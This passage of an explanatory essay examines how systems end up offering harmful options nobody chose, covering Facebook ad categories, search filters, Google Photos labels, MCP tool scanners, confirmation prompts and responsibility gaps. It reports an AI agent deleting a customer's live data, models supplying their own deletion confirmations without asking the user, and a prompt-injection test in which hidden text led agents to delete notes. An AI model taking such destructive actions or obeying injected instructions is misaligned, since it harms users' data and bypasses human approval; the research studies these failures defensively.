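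The search company itself can learn what people search for by reading its query log, as Microsoft's researchers did with Bing's, and doesn't need to crawl its own product for that. It might still crawl the product to collect the generator's output and check what gets past its filters, since the log contains only the input.

### Reading the code behind the options

Reading the code that generates the options can reveal a problem before the system produces any output. A reviewer who saw that Facebook's software turned every profile answer into a category could have asked what people write in profiles. But the words "Jew hater" were in the data, so nobody could have found them in the code. This method suits an agent's tools better, because the code determines what a tool can do.

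*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a scanner that searches a server's code and tool descriptions for words and patterns associated with risky abilities, such as writing files, running commands or connecting to the internet. The scanner can also run the server in an isolated environment, send it test inputs and record which files, commands and connections the server uses.

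Huang and colleagues tested the pattern search on 491 samples from a public collection of deceptive tool descriptions, based on 45 real servers. It flagged 367, or 74.7%. They also report that it caught 100% of the samples that contained explicit signs of a risky ability, but this is nearly true by definition, since the search looks for those signs. The 124 samples it missed are more informative, because a real tool's description may also lack them.

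They then tested both methods on nine servers made vulnerable for training purposes. Reading the code caught both of the servers written in Python and none of the seven in JavaScript, a language the scanner can't yet read. Running the servers caught all nine, but the test included no harmless servers, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored just as well. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, although their faults ranged from outdated components to a misleading name. The scanner may have been flagging something that ordinary JavaScript servers also do.

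Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Agent Smith in Action*, collecting 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025. TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, appeared in 57% of the servers and Python in 44%, so a scanner that reads only Python would miss much of what people use.

Researchers built a scanner, SCAN-MCP, that finds the code behind each tool on a server and has a language model summarise what the tool takes in and what it can affect. For every ordered pair of tools, the scanner asks the model whether the first could feed or enable the second. It then applies fixed rules to keep only chains of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end in something dangerous, and the model drafts a test for each chain. The scanner produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 involved more than one tool.

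People checked all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and confirmed 124, or 83%. Of the 20 reports about chains, they confirmed 19. When they ran only the last tool of each confirmed chain, the harmful effect never occurred, so a review of those tools one at a time could easily have passed them. The 19 chains came from only nine servers, though, each with fewer than 50 tools.

On the same sample, the researchers confirmed 51% of the reports from a language model used without these steps, 37% of those from a Tencent scanner and 19% of those from Semgrep, which searches code for fixed patterns. A Cisco scanner made two reports, both wrong.

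These percentages describe false alarms. It is harder to measure how many flaws the scanners miss, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws on those 100 servers. But Zha and colleagues published how many confirmed flaws both SCAN-MCP and each other scanner found, which is enough for the two-team estimate. The table covers flaws in single tools, of which SCAN-MCP found 105.

| Second scanner | Flaws it found | Shared with SCAN-MCP | Found by either | Estimated total |
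|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 27 | 22 | 110 | 129 |
| Tencent's scanner | 70 | 27 | 148 | 272 |
| Language model alone | 58 | 14 | 149 | 435 |

The estimate of 129 is too low, because SCAN-MCP and Tencent's scanner together found 148. Semgrep and SCAN-MCP presumably both catch the obvious flaws, just as both teams found the slurs. The estimate of 435 could be too high if the scanners sometimes described the same flaw differently and the researchers counted it twice. With such a wide range, about the only safe conclusion is that SCAN-MCP found at most 71% of the single-tool flaws (105 of at least 148).

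The scanner misses some flaws because its filters are designed to discard doubtful reports. When Zha and colleagues switched the filters off, it found 44 more real flaws, but the number of reports rose from 150 to 519. The scanner also left out about 11% of all the tools because it could not locate their code. It checks only combinations within one server, while an agent is usually connected to several.

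Checking across servers need not be slow or expensive. Scoring a pair of tools on a 22-tool server took 0.44 seconds and cost about $0.0004. At those rates, scoring all 8,010 ordered pairs among 90 tools would take about an hour and cost a little over $3, compared with the 23 hours estimated earlier for a person.

Neither scanner would have helped PocketOS much. Both examine MCP servers, which PocketOS's agent bypassed, and the delete command worked as intended, so it had no flaw to find.

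### When would a deletion be unsafe?

Engineers in aviation and other fields use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to find commands that can cause accidents even when they work properly. Analysts start by listing the losses to avoid and drawing a diagram of who or what can give commands to each part of the system. They then ask when each command would be unsafe. They consider four possibilities, shown here for a command that deletes a storage volume.

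| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It isn't given when needed | A customer has to erase personal data, and a forgotten copy remains |
| It is given when it shouldn't be | The volume holds live data that the caller takes for a test copy |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A script deletes the old volume before it has finished copying the data to a new one |
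| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The deletion carries on to the backups |

Next, the analysts ask how each of these could happen, and especially what the caller might wrongly believe. For the live data in the second row, they would look at what the caller sees before sending the request. At Railway, the request didn't show whether the data were live. They would also ask who can send the request. Those people would have included anyone with a token like the one PocketOS had made for its domains.

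This is easy to say after the event, and a team at Railway might have filled in the table without thinking of the token. But the analysis doesn't require anyone to predict AI agents, since a tired employee or a faulty script could act on the same mistaken assumption. It also covers failures that scanners aren't designed to detect, because it starts from the possible loss and applies even when the code has no fault.

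At an hour each, analysing Cloudflare's 2,500 endpoints this way would take more than a year of full-time work, so it makes sense to start with destructive actions. An organisation with 50,000 ad categories has too many to analyse individually, but it can analyse the step that creates them. Asking when it would be unsafe to turn a user's profile answer into a category leads fairly quickly to cases where the answer is an insult or a threat.

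### When to audit again

An audit covers only the options a system offers on the day of the audit. Even a perfect review of Facebook's categories would have gone out of date as people edited their profiles, and Instagram's search box produced new variations of a banned term within days. Any change to the data, the permissions or the connected services can add a harmful option, so the organisation should check again after each change.

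Harmful options are easiest to catch when a change to code introduces them. Huang and colleagues suggest running their scanner whenever a developer proposes a change and rejecting the change if the risk is critical. But such a scan would not have caught the problem with Google's map keys, because the websites' code stayed the same while someone enabled Gemini elsewhere in the project. Enabling a service also has to trigger a check of every existing credential that will work with it.

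The new check can be much smaller than the original audit. If a list of 50,000 gains 500 entries a day, a reviewer who compares today's export with yesterday's has only 500 to read, which takes about 17 minutes at two seconds each. The same comparison works for an agent's tools. When a server adds one tool to an agent that already has 90, a person has 90 new pairs to check, which takes about half an hour at the rate used earlier.

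Comparing lists misses an option that becomes harmful while its entry stays the same. A person's name may be a harmless search suggestion until that person is accused of a crime, and a delete command becomes more dangerous when a customer stops making backups. So an organisation also needs to repeat the full audit from time to time, even if the list has not changed.

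## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

An organisation that finds a harmful option can delete it, filter out similar ones, or require a person to confirm it before it takes effect. Researchers have measured deletion in political advertising, filtering in search boxes, and confirmation in AI agents.

### What political advertisers used instead

In January 2022 Facebook made its largest cut to the interests that advertisers could target, removing options connected with health, race, political affiliation, religion and sexual orientation. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) examined what political advertisers did in the month before that November's US midterm elections. In that month 22,479 accounts ran political ads, and together they targeted 14,662 different interests.

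The researchers were looking for proxies, innocent-looking interests that people of one party or race are much more likely to have. It is hard to tell from an interest's name whether it is a proxy. For example, the people Facebook listed as interested in *The Breakfast Club*, a 1985 film, were predominantly Black, probably because its software had confused the film with a radio show of the same name.

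The researchers ignored the names and measured who was in each audience. They took voter records from seven southern states where voters report their race, and drew random samples of two million Republicans, Democrats, white voters, Black voters and Hispanic voters. They uploaded each sample to Facebook as a custom audience. They didn't have to run any ads, because Facebook's ad tool estimated how many people in the sample an ad could reach, first in total and then among those with a particular interest.

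For example, the tool could reach 903,884 of the Republicans, and 111,374 of them (12.32%) had an interest in Ted Nugent, a musician and outspoken Republican. Among the Democrats it was 43,085 out of 822,108, or 5.24%. The skew is the difference between the two shares divided by their sum:

(12.32 − 5.24) / (12.32 + 5.24) = 0.40

A skew of 1 means that only Republicans have the interest, −1 that only Democrats do, and 0 that both are equally likely to have it. If Facebook had as many Democrats as Republicans, a skew of 0.40 would mean an audience that was 70% Republican.

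The researchers checked their measure of political skew against a second one. For each interest, they looked up the Facebook pages popular with people who had that interest and the partisanship of Twitter users who shared links to those pages' websites. The two measures correlated at 0.51, and at 0.66 after the researchers dropped the four most common websites. Sites like Walmart's carry little information, since Walmart came up for 90% of interests.

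The table shows some of the interests advertisers spent the most on. Positive numbers mean the audience leans Republican or white, and negative numbers mean it leans Democratic or Black.

| Interest | Spent on ads aimed at these people | Spent on ads that excluded them | Party skew | White–Black skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | $6.6m | $0.0m | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Joe Rogan (podcast host) | $0.3m | $3.7m | 0.10 | 0.03 |
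| Kid Rock (musician) | $0.0m | $3.7m | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Ted Nugent | $0.1m | $3.0m | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| *Duck Dynasty* (reality show) | $0.7m | $1.6m | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Clint Eastwood | $0.0m | $1.4m | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| *Black-ish* (sitcom) | $1.3m | $0.0m | −0.41 | −0.69 |
| The Shade Room (celebrity news) | $1.2m | $0.0m | −0.74 | −0.88 |

An ad can use several interests, so the same dollar may appear in more than one row. Most of the biggest spending went to openly political interests with little skew. But the $3 million spent on ads that Ted Nugent's fans won't see is hard to explain without a political motive. The skew of −0.88 for The Shade Room means that a Black voter was about 16 times as likely as a white voter to have that interest, so someone who wanted to reach or avoid Black voters had little need for the racial categories that Facebook had deleted.

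Both parties used proxies. Of the interests that Republican-leaning accounts used, 46.7% leaned Republican and 9.6% leaned Democratic. Democratic-leaning accounts spent a median of $14,696 per Democratic-leaning interest, compared with $1,387 per Republican-leaning one. An interest's partisan lean accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how the parties divided their spending on targeting, so advertisers clearly had other reasons too. For example, an ad aimed at hunters may simply be about hunting. Facebook publishes weekly totals for each advertiser, which made it hard to match interests to particular ads.

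Deletion probably made partisan targeting less precise, at least for advertisers who didn't look hard for substitutes. None of the proxies was perfect. For example, excluding everyone interested in Ted Nugent still leaves nearly 88% of the Republicans in the audience. The study doesn't rule out an effect from deletion, because it has no earlier data for comparison. Facebook began publishing targeting data in May 2022, after the deletion.

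According to Sapiezynski and colleagues, deletion also harms other people. Small campaigns lack the data analysts that larger ones use to find good proxies, although Facebook had defended political advertising as a help to candidates with little money. Outsiders have more trouble seeing what advertisers are doing. Users lose some control, because Facebook's ad settings only let them opt out of interests that are on the list. Someone who doesn't want ads based on their politics would have to guess that they should opt out of *Duck Dynasty* instead.

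Deleting the "Jew hater" category stopped Facebook from selling an audience under that name, which was a large part of the problem. But the people in that audience stayed in Facebook's data, and an advertiser could look for them through other shared interests, such as a neo-Nazi band.

### Which groups do search filters protect?

A filter can remove harmful options nobody has seen before, provided they resemble something its makers had in mind. Leidinger and Rogers (2023), in *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, compared how Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo completed questions of the form "Why are [group] so" for groups in eight categories. The search engines heavily suppressed stereotypes about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and peoples, but were much less strict about age and gender.

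Google filtered its autocompletions the most and Yahoo by far the least. The researchers' slides for a later workshop, *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?*, give some examples. Google still suggested that women are "sensitive" and "controlling", and the second most heavily filtered search engine suggested that men are "shallow" and "self-absorbed". Yahoo suggested that Jews are "cheap" and "rich".

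Google's published policy doesn't explain the gap. *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (Leidinger and Rogers, 2024), a follow-up on language models, quotes a 2018 version that lists age and gender identity alongside race and religion as characteristics to protect. A likelier explanation is that the filters developed in response to complaints, and that the press has given more attention to anti-Semitic suggestions than to rude ones about old people. In *Algorithmic probing* (2023), Rogers reran searches that had once produced offensive results and found that Google also filters more in English than in southern European and Balkan languages.

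Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, repeated the test in November 2023 with 146 groups, and their results give some idea of what users lose through filtering. Google suggested nothing for any of the seven groups defined by sexual orientation, and had suggestions for only 24 of 47 nationalities and nine of 30 peoples. Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, had suggestions for all 47 nationalities. It had none for boomers and hipsters, probably because few of its users search for them. Low search volume is a less plausible explanation for Google's lack of suggestions about gay people.

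When Google did respond, 53% of its suggestions changed the question or the group. Among those that kept both, over half were negative in every category except nationality, and the share was highest for age and gender. Suggestions about millennials, for example, included "soft", "lonely" and "poor". Asking why a group is "so" something probably inflates the negative share, since people seldom ask that about good traits. GPT-4 rated the suggestions, and the researchers warn that it might have misjudged some of the Chinese text.

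A search box that offers no suggestions is a small inconvenience, because people can still type the whole question. Blunt filtering is therefore more defensible for search suggestions than for a product where people have no other way to reach a blocked option.

### Google Photos without gorillas

Google Photos is a product of the second type. The app, launched in May 2015, labels what is in people's pictures so that they can search for "dog" or "bridge". Within a couple of months, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) quotes an engineer saying that the company was "working on longer-term fixes", but found the label still missing more than two years later.

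In 2023, New York Times reporters tested Google Photos again with 44 images for *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas*. It found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection contained all of them. The only primates it found were lemurs. Apple's app gave much the same results, except that a search for "gorilla" returned a picture of Gorilla Tape because the word was printed on it.

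A Google spokesman told the newspaper that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who had worked with the Photos team at Google, agreed with removing the label "at least for a while". This is a reasonable trade for most people, because they rarely need to find a gorilla and, with billions of users, even a very rare mistake will happen to someone. But two former employees said the original error happened because the training data had too few photos of Black people, and removing a label doesn't fix that. A spokesman said Google had since diversified its data. Users couldn't judge whether this had worked, because Google never restored the label.

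It is unclear whether the block still exists. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* says it was in place "nearly a decade later" but describes no test. The product has also changed. *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that by July 2026, people who had opted into search powered by Google's Gemini model could switch between it and classic search. The two versions might well treat gorillas differently.

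Blocking the word also prevents only one form of the mistake. *Dear Apple Photos* (PetaPixel, 2025) describes how Apple's app confused the writer's late grandmother, a Black woman born in Ghana, with his wife's dead dog. Removing "dog" from a photo app would be impractical.

### Two places to ask a person

The usual safeguard for AI agents is to ask a person before a destructive action, meaning one that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Under the Model Context Protocol, the host, which is the program where the agent runs, can show a prompt before it forwards a call. The server that provides the tool can instead send a question for the host to pass on to the user, which the standard calls elicitation, but only if the host supports it. A server can also label a tool as destructive or read-only, but the label has no effect unless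 the host acts on it.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code on both sides to find out how often anyone is asked for confirmation. For the servers, they took the 200 most popular code repositories from the official registry and another 800 chosen at random. They used a program to search these for tools that looked destructive, based on labels, descriptions and verbs such as "delete" or "send". Two language models from different companies then classified a sample of the tools, and a third settled their disagreements. Two people independently checked 60 of the tools and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation on 58.

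| What the server does by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Runs the tool without asking or labelling it | 70% |
| Labels the tool destructive but doesn't ask | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't pass on the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has agreed | 0.5% |

The first two rows total 90%, with a 95% interval of 82% to 95%. The split between them is much less certain, and the 70% could be anywhere from 43% to 88%.

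When Yao and colleagues had every tool in 40 of the repositories listed, they found 319 destructive ones. The search program had flagged only 54 of these. It missed the other 83%, often because the code generated the tools from tables or registered them in an unusual way. None of the missed tools required a person's answer. The 90% estimate accounts for the missed tools, but most of the study's later results cover only flagged ones.

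Requiring a confirmation setting, the third row of the table, gives weaker protection than it sounds. Some servers will not delete anything unless the call includes a setting such as "confirm = true", but the model fills in that setting. In trials with a harmless test server, one model supplied the confirmation on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user, although the user had asked for a deletion in those runs.

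Yao and colleagues also tested deletions that the user had not requested. They ran five inexpensive models through four agent toolkits, and the text that the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete a second note. Four of the models deleted the note in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. Better models may resist hidden instructions more reliably, but on a server that only labelled its tools, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded.

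Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source host programs, 25 of them applications and 16 toolkits for building agents. By default, 32 of the hosts, including all 16 toolkits, had no approval step for an ordinary tool call. Of the other nine, all applications, seven asked the user, one decided from the tool's labels, and one left the decision to a language model.

### Why each side leaves it to the other

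A server's developer can reasonably think that the host, the program the user sees, should ask the user for confirmation. Under the protocol's specification, applications should present confirmation prompts. The developer of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, switched off the server's own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Some clients do, but a server can't detect whether the host has already asked. If the server asks too, some users will have to answer twice.

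Toolkit makers leave the approval step to someone else for a similar reason. They don't know what the finished application will do, and an approval prompt makes no sense in a program that runs overnight with nobody watching. Twelve of the 16 toolkits let a developer add an approval step, but none turns one on by default.

The specification doesn't define what a server should do when it needs to prompt the user but the host can't relay the prompt. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that prompt the user by default, and 130 of them would still run in that situation. Of those, 100 would accept a confirmation from the model instead, and 30 would run without any confirmation.

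To see what this means in practice, the researchers paired each of the 269 destructive tools in their sample with each host. With the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs would run without anyone's approval. With all 41 hosts it was 74.9%. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure for applications to 47.5%, which implies that those seven nearly always ask by default. The researchers relied on documentation for these, since they couldn't read the code. (The PocketOS agent ran in Cursor too, but it bypassed MCP, so such a prompt would not have stopped it.)

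The study then estimates what would happen if one side changed its behaviour. The figures are for the 25 applications.

| Default behaviour | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs where the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool is labelled safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
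| Every destructive tool refuses unless its user has answered | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Passing on servers' requests for approval achieves little because few servers send any. Making every server require approval would stop all unapproved calls, but also make most destructive tools unusable with most of today's applications. Changing the hosts' default does the most good. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that their own servers label as safe. Including the tools that the search program missed would raise this figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

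The last column covers harmless tools that the search program had wrongly flagged. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls a day to tools like these and two to destructive ones. On average across the applications, the user would answer about 66 prompts a day now and about 167 under the new default, of which fewer than two would be about destructive calls.

These percentages count pairs of tools and hosts, not real calls, so a popular application with good defaults counts as much as an obscure one without them. Users can also make the defaults safer or less safe. About 12% of the tools counted as destructive do things a user could undo, such as renaming a project. The study records only whether a person has to answer a question, not whether they read it.

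### Do people read the prompts?

There is little direct evidence on this question. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Missing or ineffective review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. Some reports fell into both groups. A prompt may, for example, name the script to be run without showing that it deletes files.

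These reports can't show how often people approve requests without reading them, because people who prevented damage by reading carefully had nothing to report. They do suggest that many users disable approval prompts altogether, which is worse than skimming them.

People also pay less attention to other kinds of warning each time they are repeated, according to earlier work that *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reviews. It also cites usage data on Claude Code, in which experienced users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Perhaps they had stopped reading individual requests and were watching the work as a whole. Users who do this can stop an agent that is heading in the wrong direction, but not a deletion that takes nine seconds. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to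 keep moving, so a company shouldn't take it as a sign that users trust the agent.

Asking people more often could make them read each prompt less carefully, which could cancel the benefit. Hosts now ask a person about roughly 35% of the destructive pairs. If they asked about everything not labelled safe, that would rise to about 94%. The new default would therefore stop more unwanted actions unless the share of prompts that people read properly fell below 37% of its current level (35 divided by 94). If the extra prompts led people to switch on automatic approval, the new default would be worse than the old one.

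Companies have tried several ways to make agents ask for permission less often. One is a sandbox, an isolated area where an agent can act freely without affecting anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. This benefit depends on someone setting up the sandbox correctly. A sandbox that protected only local files would not have helped PocketOS, whose data were on Railway's servers.

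A user can also approve a whole plan instead of each step, or set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies rules that people without a software background write about consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. A rule like "always ask before deleting" is easier to understand than a list of commands, but a permission given in advance may not suit a later situation.

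Another approach is to let a language model decide which calls need a person's approval. Qwen Code, the only host in Yao and colleagues' study that does this by default, would spare its users many prompts, but they can't easily tell why the model allowed a particular call.

### Undo and allowlists

A delay before deletion, like Railway's 48 hours, doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt. But the company has to store the data for longer, and a customer who must erase personal information has to wait. Somebody also has to notice the mistake before the delay ends, as Crane did within ten minutes.

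Some actions can't be undone. A mail program can hold a message for a minute before sending it, but after that the recipient may have read it, and once a stranger has copied private files, the copying can't be reversed. Making deletions reversible still helps indirectly with such actions, because the host can stop asking about deletions and save its prompts for actions that are final. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, with stronger warnings if not.

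Another alternative is an allowlist. Google used one for political ads, which advertisers could target only by location, age and gender. Sapiezynski and colleagues recommend a very short list of safe criteria for high-stakes advertising, such as political ads. They specify "broad" location, presumably because a single neighbourhood can be a good proxy for race. They also point out that the less advertisers can choose, the more the platform's own software determines who sees an ad, and the results can be skewed too.

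A short allowlist also makes it practical to review combinations of tools. Cutting an agent's tools from 90 to the 15 it needs reduces the number of pairs from 4,005 to 105. At 21 seconds per pair, the review takes 37 minutes instead of 23 hours.

Allowlists are most limiting where uncommon options are valuable. A search box limited to approved suggestions would be useless for anything obscure, and an ad platform that lets advertisers target only common interests is worse for a small firm with unusual customers. People also approve bad entries, as they may have done with Facebook's "white genocide conspiracy theory" audience.

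### Which safeguard fits which cause

The right safeguard depends largely on how the harmful option came about.

| How the option arises | Safeguards that suit it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A generator creates the entry | An allowlist if a short list will do, otherwise a filter and regular sampling | Rare but useful options disappear |
| Access carries over to another purpose | Narrow tokens, no new powers for existing tokens, and a delay before deletion | More work to set up, and some scripts stop working |
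| Harmless options combine | Fewer tools per agent, and approval for the step that sends data out | The agent can do less on its own |
| Two parties each leave the check to the other | Refusal unless one party can show that somebody was asked | Refusals until both sides update their software |

The table omits deleting single entries because this removes only options that someone has already found. Deletion is still the right first response to a complaint, as long as the company also changes whatever produced the entry.

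A confirmation prompt goes to whoever is making the request, so it helps only if that person is entitled to decide. In some cases where access carries over, they aren't. For example, anyone who copied a Google Maps key from a website and used it for Gemini would have clicked "yes".

For the last row, Yao and colleagues propose a small addition to the Model Context Protocol. A host would declare that it gets a person's approval before destructive calls, so a server could refuse only when the host had not asked anyone. The gain would be modest at first. Across all 41 hosts, servers that always required an answer would refuse in 79.4% of pairs, but the host would already have asked in only 14.4% of pairs. Most of the refusals would remain because they come from hosts that never ask.

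## Is anyone responsible for an option nobody chose?

A word search, a narrower token or a two-day delay would have prevented several of the incidents described so far. In most of them there is no sign that anybody decided to leave the safeguard out. When such a harm comes to light, an organisation may be able to say truthfully that no employee chose it, and it is tempting to conclude that no employee is to blame. Written out in steps, the argument is short:

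1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they chose it or could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody chose this option, and nobody could have foreseen it.
3. So nobody is to blame for it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. If the premises are true, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for responsibility.

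### Where the worry comes from

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that it is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for a government's decisions, because so many officials contribute to them. Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Google's map keys are a good example outside government, because the developer who published a key, the colleague who later enabled Gemini and the people at Google who set the rule for keys each did something fairly sensible.

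A system can offer an option nobody chose even when only a few people are involved, though. Solid Gold Bomb had about six people, and Fowler cut down the word list himself. His only possible excuse is that he didn't know what the script would produce.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computing in 1996 and added three barriers to accountability, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) summarise. Developers dismiss errors as unavoidable bugs, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and the industry owns software without accepting liability for it. Fowler blamed "a computer error", and Facebook at first blamed an algorithm. Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion treats the agent as a culprit by having it "confess".

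The term "responsibility gap" became established in 2004 with Matthias's *The responsibility gap*, which argues that responsibility requires control. A machine's manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold fits neither case. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible.

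Most of the systems in the earlier cases were much simpler than this lift. The T-shirt script didn't learn anything, and Fowler could have seen every slogan it would produce by reading his own list. Facebook's categories are closer to the lift, because users kept adding new ones and so had some of the control that the programmers gave up. The PocketOS agent is closer still. Matthias also argues that society can't do without learning machines, since simpler ones can't handle tasks like traffic control. That is a weak excuse for an advertising menu, since Facebook managed with about 5,000 profile terms that its staff had read.

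In a footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate issue. For generated options, it is close to the main issue, because somebody decided to put the generator into service.

*The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), by the former banking regulator Dan Davies, approaches the problem through management. Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that produces "a decision that nobody seems to have made", so no one can be held accountable for it. In a 2025 interview with Salon, *Why the world stopped making sense*, Davies recalls setting out to write about how terrible this was and realising after a year that some sinks are necessary. For example, a judge is supposed to apply the law, not a personal opinion.

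According to the passages quoted in Working Library's *Unaccountability machine*, an accountability sink breaks the link that lets feedback from the people affected by a decision change how the system operates. Facebook's ad categories never had that link. The company showed them to advertisers, but the Jewish users who had most reason to object never saw them.

Sinks can also protect the people who work in them from blame. *Accountability sinks*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes software teams that test two versions of a feature and automatically keep the one with better numbers, because then nobody can be fired for a bad judgement. Davies writes in a newsletter, *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, that managers create some sinks to protect themselves, and that others result from making decisions on a very large scale. An outsider usually can't tell which type a sink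 is, so the absence of an owner is poor evidence that nobody is at fault.

### How organisations decide without solving the problem

Competent people can launch a product without anyone settling an obvious question about it. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) offered an explanation in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, based largely on studies of universities. They compared an occasion for choice to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. What gets settled depends heavily on timing and on who happens to be paying attention.

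They turned this idea into a computer simulation with ten choices, 20 problems and ten decision makers. In each of 20 periods, every decision maker works on the available choice that is closest to being made, and the program assigns unsolved problems to choices by a similar rule. A choice is made once people have put enough effort into it to deal with the problems attached to it at that moment.

A choice can be made in three ways. People may solve the problems attached to it, which the researchers call resolution. They may make the choice quickly while the problems are attached to something else, which is a decision by oversight. Or the problems may move to a different choice and the original one then goes through without them, which is a decision by flight.

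Over 324 runs, the simulated organisations made an average of nine of their ten choices but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved. Only 40% of the choices resolved any problems. In the versions with a hierarchy, important choices that came up early were made by oversight or flight 86% of the time, compared with 54% for unimportant ones. Cohen and his co-authors link this to the way important choices in complex organisations "often appear to just happen".

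Facebook's profile categories could have come about in the following way, though Facebook has published no records that would confirm it. Suppose a team is deciding whether to let advertisers target people by field of study. Someone asks what users write in that box, and someone else replies that another team reviews ads for offensive content. The first team leaves the question to the reviewers and goes ahead with the launch. But the reviewers check ads, not the audiences they target, so although both teams have made decisions, neither has decided whether to sell access to "Jew haters".

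The simulation shows that a few simple rules can produce this pattern. It can't show how often real companies behave this way, because the researchers chose the rules. It also doesn't excuse the people in the meeting. They made a choice, and it is fair to ask whether they had good reason to think the ad reviewers would handle the problem.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

The premise that people are to blame only for what they chose or could have foreseen is plausible, as long as "could have foreseen" covers things they never thought about. A driver who pulls out without looking is to blame for hitting a cyclist, even if they neither wanted nor expected to. If only conscious expectations counted, that driver would be excused. An organisation that relies on this argument therefore has to show that nobody could have foreseen the option, not just that nobody did.

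Whether anyone could have foreseen a harmful option depends on how specific the prediction had to be. Anyone who has read the comments under a news article could have predicted that some people would write hateful things in a text box, though not that one would give their field of study as "History of 'why jews ruin the world'". Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, similarly argues that executives don't have to foresee a particular mistake by a particular subordinate, because some faults are so common that any competent official should expect them and take reasonable precautions.

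It is sensible to hold people responsible only for harm they could foresee in enough detail to know what precaution to take. If users are likely to write slurs, for example, staff can search the list for them. Anyone who runs a generator knows that it might produce something bad, so if that were enough, someone would be to blame for every accident. But staff can't work out what precaution to take just from knowing that something might go wrong.

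By this test, a developer who published a map key before Gemini existed isn't to blame, but the people who launched the Gemini API may be, since they could have asked which old keys would work with it.

A second reply to the argument is that somebody chose the generator and chose not to look at what it produced. Somebody nearly always did choose the generator, but it is often doubtful that anyone chose not to look. A manager who cancels a review to save money makes that choice. In other cases nobody thought to look, and a critic has to explain why someone should have. The explanation may be an earlier failure, such as never asking what the source data contained, which raises the same question of whether anyone chose it. To justify blame, the critic eventually has to find someone who knew enough to ask and didn't.

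That person may be hard to find, because what people know about the causes and effects of their actions depends partly on how their employer organises the work, a subject Hormio explores in *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting*. If engineers never see the finished list and ad reviewers never see the audience, both may be ignorant through no fault of their own. Any blame then belongs to whoever divided the work that way without making sure that someone saw both the list and the audience.

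Failing to act is also no defence. Thompson counts omissions as well as actions among the causes for which people can be responsible. But nearly everybody failed to check Facebook's categories, including its advertisers and the press. An omission is negligent only if the person had a duty to act, and an organisation may never have given anyone the job of checking.

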